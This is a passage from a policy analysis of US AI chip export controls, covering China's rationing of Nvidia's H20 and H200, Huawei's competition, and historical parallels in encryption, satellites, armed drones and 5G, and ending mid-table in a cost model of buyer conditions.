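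That swing is small enough to be chance, and the respondents were not a random sample. The differences between countries are much larger. About seven in ten Malaysian respondents picked China, as did a similar share in Indonesia. With fewer than 200 respondents per country on average, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too small to reverse those leads.

Malaysia's purchases only partly fit this result. Its government leaned towards Huawei for the national AI system, but its commercial data centres filled up with American chips. A company that must deliver working servers by a deadline is little influenced by opinions about which great power to align with.

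Trust probably matters more when a government is the buyer, the data is sensitive and both sides can deliver adequate chips. Even then, a general question about alignment is a poor guide, because the people who answered it were not choosing a supplier and faced no consequences for naming either country. It would be more useful to ask the officials who sign contracts how much extra they would pay, or how many months they would wait, for an equally good chip that no foreign government could track or cut off.

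## China: a buyer that turned down permitted American chips

Chinese officials acted on the fear that American chips could be shut off remotely well before European officials did. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the US government had just promised to let it sell in China again. Since then, the Chinese government has discouraged or rationed purchases of several chips that American rules allowed, while Chinese companies have kept trying to get them.

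### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its limits in October 2023. It is a cut-down relative of the H200. The American limits mainly concerned arithmetic speed, so Nvidia reduced that and kept the fast memory:

| Chip | Total processing performance (units) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
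| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 |

The H20 is therefore poor for training but good for inference. Chinese companies bought it in large numbers until April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that even this chip needed a licence. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales that quarter before the requirement stopped them. In mid-July, Nvidia said the US government had promised to grant licences.

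The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, called Nvidia in about two weeks later. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia to explain the risk and hand over documents, but it published no evidence that the H20 had either function. Within a week, Nvidia denied that the chip had them, in the same statement that rejected Washington's proposals.

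In August 2025 the Trump administration said it would take 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 chip sales in China. Bloomberg then reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work, but had not published a ban. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the quarter to July, and that the US government had not yet published a regulation on its 15 percent share. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if the two governments resolved their disagreements. It sold about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call.

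After the Chinese advice on the H20, the Financial Times reported in September that the regulator had told China's biggest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had also made for China.

### The H200

President Trump then offered a much better chip, the H200. On 3 December 2025, when reporters asked Jensen Huang whether Beijing would let companies buy it, he said, "We have no clue" (Taipei Times, 2025). The administration announced on 8 December that it would allow the sales, and BIS set out the licensing terms in January.

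This time Washington wanted 25 percent, which it collected as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States before sending them on to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says the government chose this route to collect the money. A direct charge on exports would have been legally risky because the US Constitution forbids export taxes.

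By May 2026 the United States had approved chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Beijing was slower to allow purchases. In July Chinese officials told companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of the chips for training, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. The total might be under 200,000, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference.

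The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips. If all ten companies had the full allowance, Washington had cleared a million chips and Beijing was prepared to admit less than a fifth of them to the mainland. Most had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

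By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Two people told Reuters that another 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong. The chips in Hong Kong would draw about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

In August Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from data-centre computing in China in the quarter to 25 October, but it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's family there. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason. Nvidia had said in its filing for the previous quarter, described in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), that Chinese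 restrictions had prevented it from selling every H200 its licences covered.

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with these sales. At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s, which fits deliveries of about 10,000 to each of ten companies. A further 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Middlemen may hold many of them, or Nvidia may not count a chip as sold until the customer receives it. The two sources may also have been wrong.

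### What Chinese companies wanted

Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules. The cards' combined list price was more than $35 billion, or about $12,000 each. The order is the clearest sign that the companies wanted permitted American chips. It is unclear how many Beijing will allow into the country, given its advice about the RTX Pro 6000D a year earlier.

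Buyers also went to the unofficial market. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington bars Nvidia from selling to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Some public bodies may have been buying too. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports a university procurement result that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. That is about 75 percent more than the asking price of a Huawei 950DT, but the H200 has about twice the rated performance and works with Nvidia's software.

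Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, which needed no American licence until a November 2026 rule required one for large clusters. Renting also avoided the Chinese import permit and gave companies access to Blackwell chips that they could not legally buy. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, banking committee chair Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up work on their models (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

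The companies' reasons were mostly practical. Huawei could not supply enough chips, and a company that switched in the middle of developing a model would fall behind its competitors while it rewrote its code.

### Whether Huawei has overtaken Nvidia

Eric Xu's claim that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China is based on Huawei's own data, and the company admits that Nvidia's share is hard to measure, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* ("The Head of Huawei", 2026). Morgan Stanley had similarly forecast in May that Huawei would take 62 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, 14 percent, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*.

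The claim is plausible for the full year, but Huawei's lead may be fragile because it depends partly on the Chinese government limiting its main competitor, Nvidia. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, or an average of $3 billion a quarter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter, while Beijing was holding most of them back. If Beijing allowed the full RTX Pro 5500 order, it would be worth almost three times the AI chip revenue Huawei expects for the year.

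### Why Beijing held back

The regulator's security concerns had some basis, because members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, with its location checks, less than three months before the summons. The bill was meant to stop smuggling, but it also gave Chinese officials a reason to discourage legal sales. If they expected the United States to look for ways to disable China's computers, they had reason to be cautious even without proof of a hidden switch.

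Allowing H200s for training but not for inference would also be a sensible precaution, because disabling an inference cluster could cut millions of people off from a service at once, while disabling a training cluster would delay a company's next model. But suspicion of an American shut-off doesn't explain why Beijing admitted some H200s and left most in Hong Kong, since a shut-off would work just as well in Hong Kong.

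Beijing's wish to support Chinese chipmakers explains more of its refusal. By the time Huang won permission to sell the H200, Beijing had begun to encourage the use of Chinese chips, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report. Huawei is weakest in training and much closer to Nvidia in inference, so officials let in American chips where Chinese ones could not yet replace them and kept the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

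Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so blocking an H200 sale does not add an Ascend sale this year. But the restrictions can help Chinese chipmakers in other ways. Huawei has been able to raise its prices, and investors in new factories can expect customers. Engineers who can't get Nvidia chips also have to learn Huawei's software, which makes Ascend easier for the next company to adopt.

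A third explanation comes from McGuire, who wrote soon after the H200 decision that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. He argued that Chinese companies were so short of computing power that the only other explanation was that officials did not understand the shortage, which he thought much less likely.

That fits 2025 well. Beijing turned down the H20, and within months Washington offered a chip with more than six times the processing power. It fits 2026 less well, because Beijing then restricted the better chip too. If the Hong Kong figure is right, the tactic now also means giving up a great deal of computing power. DeepSeek researchers estimate that a 910C does 60 percent of an H100's work, so 600,000 H200s would match at least a million 910Cs, which is as many chips as Huawei makes in all of 2026 in McGuire's middle scenario.

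Beijing might still be rationing H200s in the hope of getting Blackwell chips. The American defence bill would ban Blackwell sales for 18 months, which offers a rough test. If Chinese officials are bargaining for Blackwell, they will have less reason to wait once the bill becomes law and could release the chips in Hong Kong. If they are protecting Huawei, they will probably keep rationing H200s until Chinese factories can meet more of the demand.

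Support for domestic industry seems the best explanation of the policy in 2026, with security as an additional reason that is useful to give in public. The two are hard to separate, because Chinese officials see dependence on American chips as a security risk even if the chips contain nothing hidden. Different agencies may also have different motives. The internet regulator is responsible for security, while the industry ministry and the state planning commission, which Reuters asked about the imports, have to consider chipmakers' interests.

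### Would sales have kept China dependent?

Huang argues that the United States gave up a position it could have kept. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls. As long as Chinese engineers wrote for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, each new model made Nvidia's chips more useful, and Huawei had few customers to fund its research. In remarks prepared for a House interview on 1 December 2026, he called restricting American suppliers "the same mistake we made with 5G" and said it could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to grow and set standards.

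Huang's other statements weaken the argument. In May 2026 he said that China had all the chips it needed, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. If that were true, American sales would no longer create much dependence, but the unmet orders and tripled prices suggest otherwise. Nvidia would also earn a great deal from the Chinese market, which Huang has valued at $50 billion a year.

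The alternative view is that China would have pursued self-sufficiency whatever Washington did. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the United States restricted AI chip exports to China. The United States probably strengthened China's resolve by openly trying to make it dependent. In July 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese officials found the remark insulting and that it had hardened their attitude to the H20.

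One view is right about the Chinese government and the other about Chinese companies. The government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, but companies kept buying from Nvidia until the controls made its supply unreliable. In terms of the earlier comparison, the controls raised the companies' $K$, their expected loss from a cut-off, which gave them a commercial reason to buy Chinese chips as the government had been asking. Washington could not reverse that by offering the H200, because by then Huawei was stronger and the Chinese government wanted to protect it. The refusals of 2025 and 2026 are therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if Nvidia had never had to stop selling.

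It is also hard to keep Chinese buyers dependent on American chips while limiting how good those chips can be. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that the world's AI should run on American technology, but that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. China would then get older or weaker chips, which would keep its companies dependent only while they were better than the chips available at home. According to Morgan Stanley's figures, Huawei's 950 and Cambricon's latest chip already run models 50 to 150 percent faster than the H20. To keep Chinese companies buying, Washington would have to raise the limit each time Huawei's chips improved.

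Each increase would also help Chinese laboratories. McGuire estimated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with those laboratories, wrote in July that the United States should not sell China powerful chips at all. Even if Huang is right that sales would slow Huawei down, the United States would be accepting stronger Chinese AI models now in return for a weaker Chinese chip industry later. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how soon the most dangerous uses of AI will arrive, which can't be determined from chip sales.

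### Countries without a chip industry

Most foreign buyers have no domestic chipmaker like Huawei. When Chinese officials turn down an Nvidia chip, they can hope that the money will help build a domestic industry. Egyptian or Malaysian officials who did the same would be supporting another country's industry. The value of China's outside option ($V_a$) includes factories, trained engineers and freedom from foreign pressure, while Malaysia's includes only what the imported Ascend chips can do, and Malaysia would still depend on a foreign power.

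The security argument applies better to other countries, although, as in Egypt, it is also a reason to avoid Chinese suppliers. Few governments could bargain as China has. Beijing could risk refusing the H20 because Nvidia badly wanted the Chinese market, and no country in Southeast Asia or Africa has one nearly as large. South Korea is closer to China's position, since it makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory and has its own AI chip designers, but it depends on the United States for its defence.

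Malaysia has a similar split between its government and its data-centre companies. China's government had unusual power over its companies, yet they still bought American chips through middlemen, rented them abroad and ordered millions of weaker cards. A government that distrusted American chips but had less control over its companies would find it harder to make them refuse the chips.

Beijing's restrictions also affect how many chips Huawei can offer these countries. Chinese companies that can't get the H200s stuck in Hong Kong look for other chips, often Huawei's. If Beijing released all 600,000 H200s, they could meet demand that would otherwise take about a million of Huawei's 910Cs, and Huawei might then have more chips to offer Egypt or Malaysia. Selling more American chips to China could therefore make it easier for other countries to refuse American conditions.

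## Four earlier cases: encryption, satellites, armed drones and 5G

Huawei has had so few chips to export that none of the chip cases so far shows what buyers do when a rival can deliver as much as they want. Rival suppliers came closer to meeting demand for encryption, satellites, armed drones and 5G networks. In the first three cases, the US government restricted what American companies could sell. In 5G, there was no leading American supplier, and the US government pressed other countries to give up a Chinese one.

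### Encryption and the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In the early 1990s American law treated encryption products as munitions, and companies needed a State Department licence to export most of them. They could sell mass-market software abroad fairly freely if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys.

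Such keys protected data only briefly. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study ordered by Congress, describes how an MIT undergraduate broke 40-bit encryption in eight days on a single $83,000 computer. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,750 years to try every key of the 56-bit American standard, DES. Banks were exempt from the limit, and foreign branches of American firms could usually get a licence for stronger products, but most other foreign customers got the weak version.

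In April 1993 the White House offered manufacturers a way around the limit, called the Clipper chip. A device containing it would have strong encryption, designed by the National Security Agency (NSA) with 80-bit keys, and the manufacturer could export it freely. In return, the US government would be able to unlock whatever the device encrypted:

1. Two devices agreed on a key for their conversation.
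2. The chip locked a copy of that key with another key, unique to the chip, and sent the locked copy along with the call.
3. Two government agencies each held half of the chip's unique key.
4. Investigators with legal authority could record the call, obtain both halves and recover the key to the conversation.

Matt Blaze, a cryptographer then working for AT&T, found a flaw in the design. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it got a valid-looking locked copy of the key, but it checked the copy with a number only 16 bits long. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze 2011) explains that a user could try about 65,000 fakes until one passed, then use the strong encryption without the government being able to read the messages.

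AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the Clipper chip. It was a telephone attachment that cost more than $1,000. The FBI bought about 9,000 of them to get the market started, but manufacturers built very little other Clipper equipment.

Clipper's failure is weaker evidence about foreign buyers than it seems. Americans could legally use any encryption they liked, and few of them wanted Clipper either. The chip was expensive, and ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt data in software. A cheaper product might have sold better even with government access, though probably not to anyone worried about American spying.

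The Clinton administration tried again in October 1996, with terms more like those of today's chip licences. Companies could export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery" products, which would let investigators obtain the keys. Each licence lasted six months, and a company that made too little progress could lose it. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* notes that the policy was also meant to influence products sold in the United States, since most companies didn't want to pay for two versions.

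Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop key recovery products, and its membership grew past fifty. Joining required little of companies and brought immediate export relief, so the membership is weak evidence that they accepted the conditions. Jim Bidzos, whose encryption company RSA had joined, publicly attacked key recovery a year later. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse such schemes, the European Commission rejected them, and around the end of the year the administration gave up on them.

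Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven former officials, executives, campaigners and other participants for *A Milestone in Encryption Control* about why Washington gave up. Most thought the main reason was the industry's warning that foreigners would not buy products whose keys Washington could obtain. A former technical director at the NSA disagreed and gave more weight to court rulings against the export rules. Only a fifth of the people contacted agreed to talk, and they were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, but they included the official who co-chaired the president's committee on encryption.

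Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer in the early 1990s, said nobody had looked closely at the industry's warning about foreign buyers. He suggested companies could perhaps have sold a version in Turkey with its keys held there, under Turkish court orders. So the policy, much like the Diffusion Rule, seems to have ended largely because of an untested prediction about those buyers.

### Whether foreign encryption filled the gap

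By March 1996, a survey by Trusted Information Systems had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide. Yet the National Research Council concluded that foreign companies had not filled the gap left by the export limits. Few of them offered what most corporate customers wanted, which was encryption inside general-purpose software such as word processors or document-sharing programs. Some of the foreign stand-alone products were also badly designed, including a British program that accepted a single-character key.

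The council therefore thought the limits had slowed the spread of encryption abroad. It was cautious about how much, because few people used encryption even in the United States, where no limits applied.

Three years later the foreign products had improved. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 of them from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES, and on average the foreign products were comparable in quality to American ones. A group campaigning against the controls partly funded the study. The count also doesn't show how widely each product was sold or used.

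Hoffman and colleagues also cite an official advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company that offered stronger encryption than German banks could get in American web browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software and was expanding into other kinds of online commerce. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. A restriction on one small component had helped a foreign company win a much larger market, although the committee presumably chose Brokat as a striking example.

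Some foreign companies used the controls in their advertising, warning of red tape and weak encryption. According to the same committee, foreign governments and security companies often told customers that all American encryption had a back door. Such claims could make buyers distrust even products that had none, as fear of kill switches can with AI chips.

Nobody knew how much business American companies had lost. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. A customer might have chosen a foreign product mainly for its price, and one who never approached an American company left no record. Companies were reluctant to complain openly because they feared it would hurt their next licence application. Nvidia's customers have the same reason to keep quiet, so their silence is poor evidence that they don't mind the conditions.

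In January 2000 the US government greatly simplified its rules on encryption exports, so ordinary companies abroad could buy strong American encryption. The buyers who worried the NSA most still faced checks. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale, required reports afterwards and kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

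### Satellites on the munitions list

In March 1999, on orders from Congress, the US government moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's munitions list. Two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had allegedly helped China work out why its rockets had failed while carrying American-made satellites (Hoffner 2020, *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*). Members of Congress feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles.

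The munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), slowed almost every stage of a sale. An American manufacturer needed approval to discuss technical details with the customer, arrange insurance, ship the satellite to its launch site and help ground staff fly it, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. European companies could offer comparable satellites without these delays. From 2002, the French company Alcatel Space marketed satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by the rules. A buyer could launch one of these on a Chinese rocket, which it could not do with an American satellite.

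Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to the American rules and placed at least six orders with European and Israeli companies instead. Some customers in friendly countries also switched. Arabsat, an operator owned by Arab states, ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium in 2003 rather than from Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Telesat Canada chose Astrium for similar reasons. American manufacturers did not bid for three to six other contracts because they expected trouble with licences.

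The rules also affected parts. Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) reported that Com Dev, a Canadian component maker, had reduced its dependence on American suppliers because of licensing delays. Indonesia's Indosat was having a satellite built in Europe without ITAR-controlled parts so that a Chinese rocket could launch it.

### How much market share the rules cost

American companies lost a large share of the world satellite market after 1999, but estimates of the loss differ. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) used figures from the industry's trade association. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) produced the figures that officials later cited most.

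| Source | American share before the change | American share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | 75 percent | 45 percent, in late 2000 |
| The Space Review | 83 percent on average | 50 percent, by the mid-2000s |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | 63 percent, 1996–1998 | 41 percent, 2002–2005 |
| Hoffner | – | 69 percent, in 2013 |

The drop to 45 percent may have come too soon for the rule change to have caused it. Analysts usually record a satellite's revenue at launch, two or three years after the order. If the trade association did this too, customers had ordered most of the satellites in its figures for 2000 before the rules changed.

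There were other causes. Hoffner argues that the 2001 telecoms crash hurt American manufacturers badly. Europe and China wanted their own space industries anyway. The State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

Hoffner's best evidence is that the American share recovered to 69 percent in 2013, while the rules still applied. He concedes that it might have been higher without them. But the recovery is hard to reconcile with the fear that customers who left would never come back.

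Estimates of lost sales vary as much as the market shares do. In an Air Force Research Laboratory survey, space companies reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales to licensing problems from 2003 to 2006, or about $0.6 billion a year. SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA* reports that a trade association put the cost to satellite manufacturers at $20.8 billion from 1999 to 2009, or nearly $2 billion a year. Both figures came from the space industry, which wanted looser rules.

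Hoffner reports that in a later survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment*, 257 respondents (22.5 percent of those who answered) said the rules had led foreign organisations to avoid American products or design them out. Such a survey can show that substitution happened but not how much money it involved.

Because of the rules, American companies clearly lost their Chinese customers and probably lost some orders from friendly countries. The evidence that the rules caused most of the fall in market share is much weaker.

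### Parts that turned out to be American

The Spacebus 4000, the most successful "ITAR-free" satellite, had contained controlled American parts all along. Hoffner reports that several American suppliers had sold parts for it without the required licences, and that some paid fines after a State Department investigation. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had dropped the product line by 2013. SpaceNews reported that the company blamed the State Department's attempts to bring every nut and bolt under ITAR.

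BIS makes a similar argument about Huawei's Ascend chips, saying they were probably made with American technology. The threat was easier to carry out against Thales because its American suppliers had to obey American law. Huawei has already lost most of its legal access to American technology, so Washington has to put pressure on Huawei's customers instead.

Congress had asked the Defense and State Departments to examine the dangers of taking satellites off the munitions list, which they did in *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). A law signed in January 2013 then allowed the change (Ostrove, *Changing U.S. Export Laws Affect Satellite Production Going Forward*), and commercial satellites went back to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014.

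Even after the reform, a European satellite with one minor American part could not go to China, so the reform did little for customers who wanted to sell to China or use its rockets. For buyers in Canada or the Gulf, it reduced the delays that had led some of them to buy from Astrium. Hoffner thinks keeping the bar on China was one of the main reasons the reform was possible, along with falling military budgets and a booming commercial space industry.

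### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a 1987 agreement to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its 35 members, including the United States, normally refuse to export any that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The American Reaper drone exceeds both limits, and for years the United States let only a few close allies have armed ones. From 2015 it was willing to consider other buyers, who had to promise to follow international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people.

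China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the regime's strictest rule would not have covered its CH-4 drone anyway, because the drone carries less than 500 kilograms. Jordan bought CH-4s after the United States turned down its request for American drones. The United Arab Emirates bought unarmed Predators from the United States and armed Wing Loongs from China. Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Egypt also bought armed Chinese drones.

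Jordan is the clearest example of a refusal followed by a Chinese sale. It is harder to say how often this happened, because Washington rarely publishes its refusals and the Chinese drones were also much cheaper. *Who's Prone to Drone?*, by the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, covers the spread of armed drones up to 2019. It found that autocracies, the governments Washington was most reluctant to supply, became more likely to acquire armed drones once China started exporting them. This would be expected if American restraint had created customers for China, but also if those governments had simply wanted a cheap drone.

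Some buyers of Chinese drones were disappointed. Jordan put its six CH-4s up for sale in 2019, only a few years after getting them. That year an American inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left Iraq with only one of its more than ten CH-4s ready to fly missions. An American official had some reason to notice the faults of Chinese equipment, but Jordan's attempt to sell also suggests that the drones performed poorly. Both countries could learn this only after buying them.

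The Trump administration made drone exports easier in 2018. In 2020 it decided to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as falling below the regime's strictest limit. It soon offered the UAE up to 18 armed Reaper-type drones for about $2.9 billion, alongside F-35 fighter jets. The UAE suspended talks on the package in December 2021. An Emirati official cited cost and restrictions on how the UAE could use the equipment. American officials were also worried about Huawei's role in the UAE's 5G network.

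The UAE government later let G42 remove its Huawei hardware to get American AI chips. The UAE could buy fighters from France and drones from China, but only the United States could supply AI chips in the quantities G42 wanted. The chip conditions also applied to one company's data centres, while the F-35 dispute involved the national phone network and the country's freedom to use its own air force.

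By then, buyers could also turn to Turkey. It had failed to get armed drones from the United States, so it developed its own, and its Bayraktar TB2 became one of the most widely exported armed drones in the world. When Canada stopped supplying the TB2's camera in 2020, Turkish industry replaced that too. Turkey thus went from refused buyer to competitor without China's help, although this took years and required an existing aerospace industry.

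### 5G networks

In 5G the leading supplier was a Chinese company, Huawei, rather than an American one. Its equipment was good and usually cheaper than that of its main rivals, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. From about 2018 American officials warned other governments that Beijing could use Huawei to spy on their networks or disrupt them. They also threatened to share less intelligence with countries that used Huawei's equipment.

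Australia excluded Huawei from 5G in 2018, Sweden in 2020 and Canada in 2022. Germany waited until 2024, when its operators agreed to remove Chinese components from their core networks by the end of 2026 and replace Chinese management software elsewhere in their networks by the end of 2029. Most governments in the Gulf, Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America did not ban Huawei.

Whether a country is allied with the United States helps predict these decisions, but far from perfectly. Thailand's operators use Huawei equipment even though the country is a treaty ally. India, which is not an ally, left Chinese companies out of its 5G trials in 2021, a year after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers. India's distrust of China probably influenced that decision more than American diplomacy did.

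Existing equipment mattered because operators built most early 5G networks on top of 4G ones, and the two had to work together. An operator that changed supplier might have to replace its 4G equipment too. In 2019 the mobile industry's trade body, the GSMA, estimated that banning Chinese suppliers would cost European operators €55 billion and delay 5G by about 18 months. The GSMA's members would have had to pay, so the estimate may be high. Even so, Germany had a great deal of Huawei equipment and was slow to act, while Australia could exclude the company before its operators had built much 5G.

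These influences are hard to separate statistically because there are only a few dozen clear national decisions, and many of the rich governments that excluded Huawei were also allied with the United States and suspicious of China. Poorer countries cared more about price and often had more Chinese equipment to begin with. A comparison of countries could show that American allies were more likely to exclude Huawei without showing that American pressure was the cause.

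Britain's change of mind is more informative because its alliance with the United States and its existing equipment stayed the same. In January 2020 it decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks, despite strong American objections. In May the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad for Huawei. British security officials concluded that Huawei would have to use unfamiliar parts and that they could no longer be confident in its products. In July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected this to cost up to £2 billion and, together with earlier restrictions, to delay 5G by two to three years.

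The export rule was not the only cause, because many members of the governing party already opposed Huawei and China's new security law in Hong Kong had damaged relations. Still, the rule achieved what years of warnings had not. It made Huawei a less reliable supplier, which in the earlier comparison raised $R_a$, the expected loss from the alternative's own risks. BIS's guidance on Ascend chips could have a similar effect on cautious buyers.

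### How closely the cases match AI chips

| Technology | Quality gap between the favoured supplier and its rivals | Rival suppliers | Need for continuing support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Large for integrated software in 1996, small for encryption itself by 1999 | Hundreds | Low |
| Satellites | Small | Two large European manufacturers and a few others | High until launch, lower afterwards |
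| Armed drones | Large in reliability, smaller in basic functions | China, Turkey and a few others | High |
| 5G | Small, and Huawei was often ahead | Huawei, and a few smaller suppliers | High |
| AI chips | About fivefold in performance | Mainly Huawei, with few chips to export | Moderate |

In the 5G row, the favoured suppliers are Ericsson and Nokia.

Of the four cases, encryption is the least like AI chips. A few good programmers could write a competing product and copy it at almost no cost, so a small company like Brokat could take advantage of an American restriction within a few years. A company that wants to compete with Nvidia needs an advanced factory and high-bandwidth memory. But CUDA gives Nvidia an advantage similar to the one American encryption had at first, when foreign products sold poorly because customers wanted encryption inside programs they already used.

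The satellite market had a few large customers who made expensive purchases and had to plan years ahead, as many AI chip buyers do. But Arabsat could avoid American licences by ordering from a respected European company, with little loss of quality and without depending on China. AI chip buyers have no such supplier. If a European or South Korean company could make chips nearly as good as Nvidia's without American technology, buyers might refuse American conditions much more readily than they do when the alternative is Huawei.

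Armed drones may be the best guide to small government projects, where a weaker product can be good enough, as Jordan expected its drones to be. A ministry that bought Ascend chips would probably discover software and maintenance problems only after installing them. But an AI chip can run for years with little help from its manufacturer, whereas a drone soon stops flying without spare parts, so a disappointed ministry might keep using its Ascend chips for simple work and buy American ones for the rest.

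5G is politically the most similar of the four to AI chips, and in both cases Huawei equipment already in countries' networks has made American demands harder to meet. But the United States has more bargaining power over AI chips because it controls the better product, whereas in 5G it was asking countries to pay more for equipment that was often no better. That advantage could shrink in countries where Huawei already runs the phone network and the government cloud.

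Rival suppliers in all four cases could also meet much of the demand that American policy diverted to them. Astrium could build Arabsat's satellites, and Chinese factories could deliver Jordan's drones. Huawei cannot yet make enough AI chips to do the same. For most buyers, the older cases are therefore a better guide to a future in which Huawei has chips to spare than to the choices they faced in 2026.

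## How much a chip exporter can demand

A buyer accepts American conditions as long as they cost it less than it would lose by refusing. Rearranging the earlier comparison gives the most that the conditions can cost before the buyer leaves:

$$C_{\max} = (V_g - P_g - K) - (V_a - P_a - R_a)$$

The first bracket is the net value of the American chips before any conditions, and the second is the net value of the best alternative. If every other option would lose money, the best alternative is to build nothing, and the second bracket is zero.

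### A ministry and an AI company

Two imaginary buyers want American processors. A ministry wants 2,000 to run government services for five years, and an AI company wants 200,000 to train and run frontier models, the most advanced kind. All the amounts below are invented, though a few roughly follow prices and performance reported in 2026.

Each American processor costs $50,000 over its life, including power and its share of the building. An Ascend chip costs $15,000 on the same basis, because Beijing subsidises it. The company needs five Ascend chips to replace one American processor, which is McGuire's estimate of the performance gap. The ministry needs only three, because it runs trained models and depends less on speed. Huawei can spare 50,000 chips for either buyer.

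| | Ministry ($ million) | Company ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work on American chips ($V_g$) | 300 | 16 |
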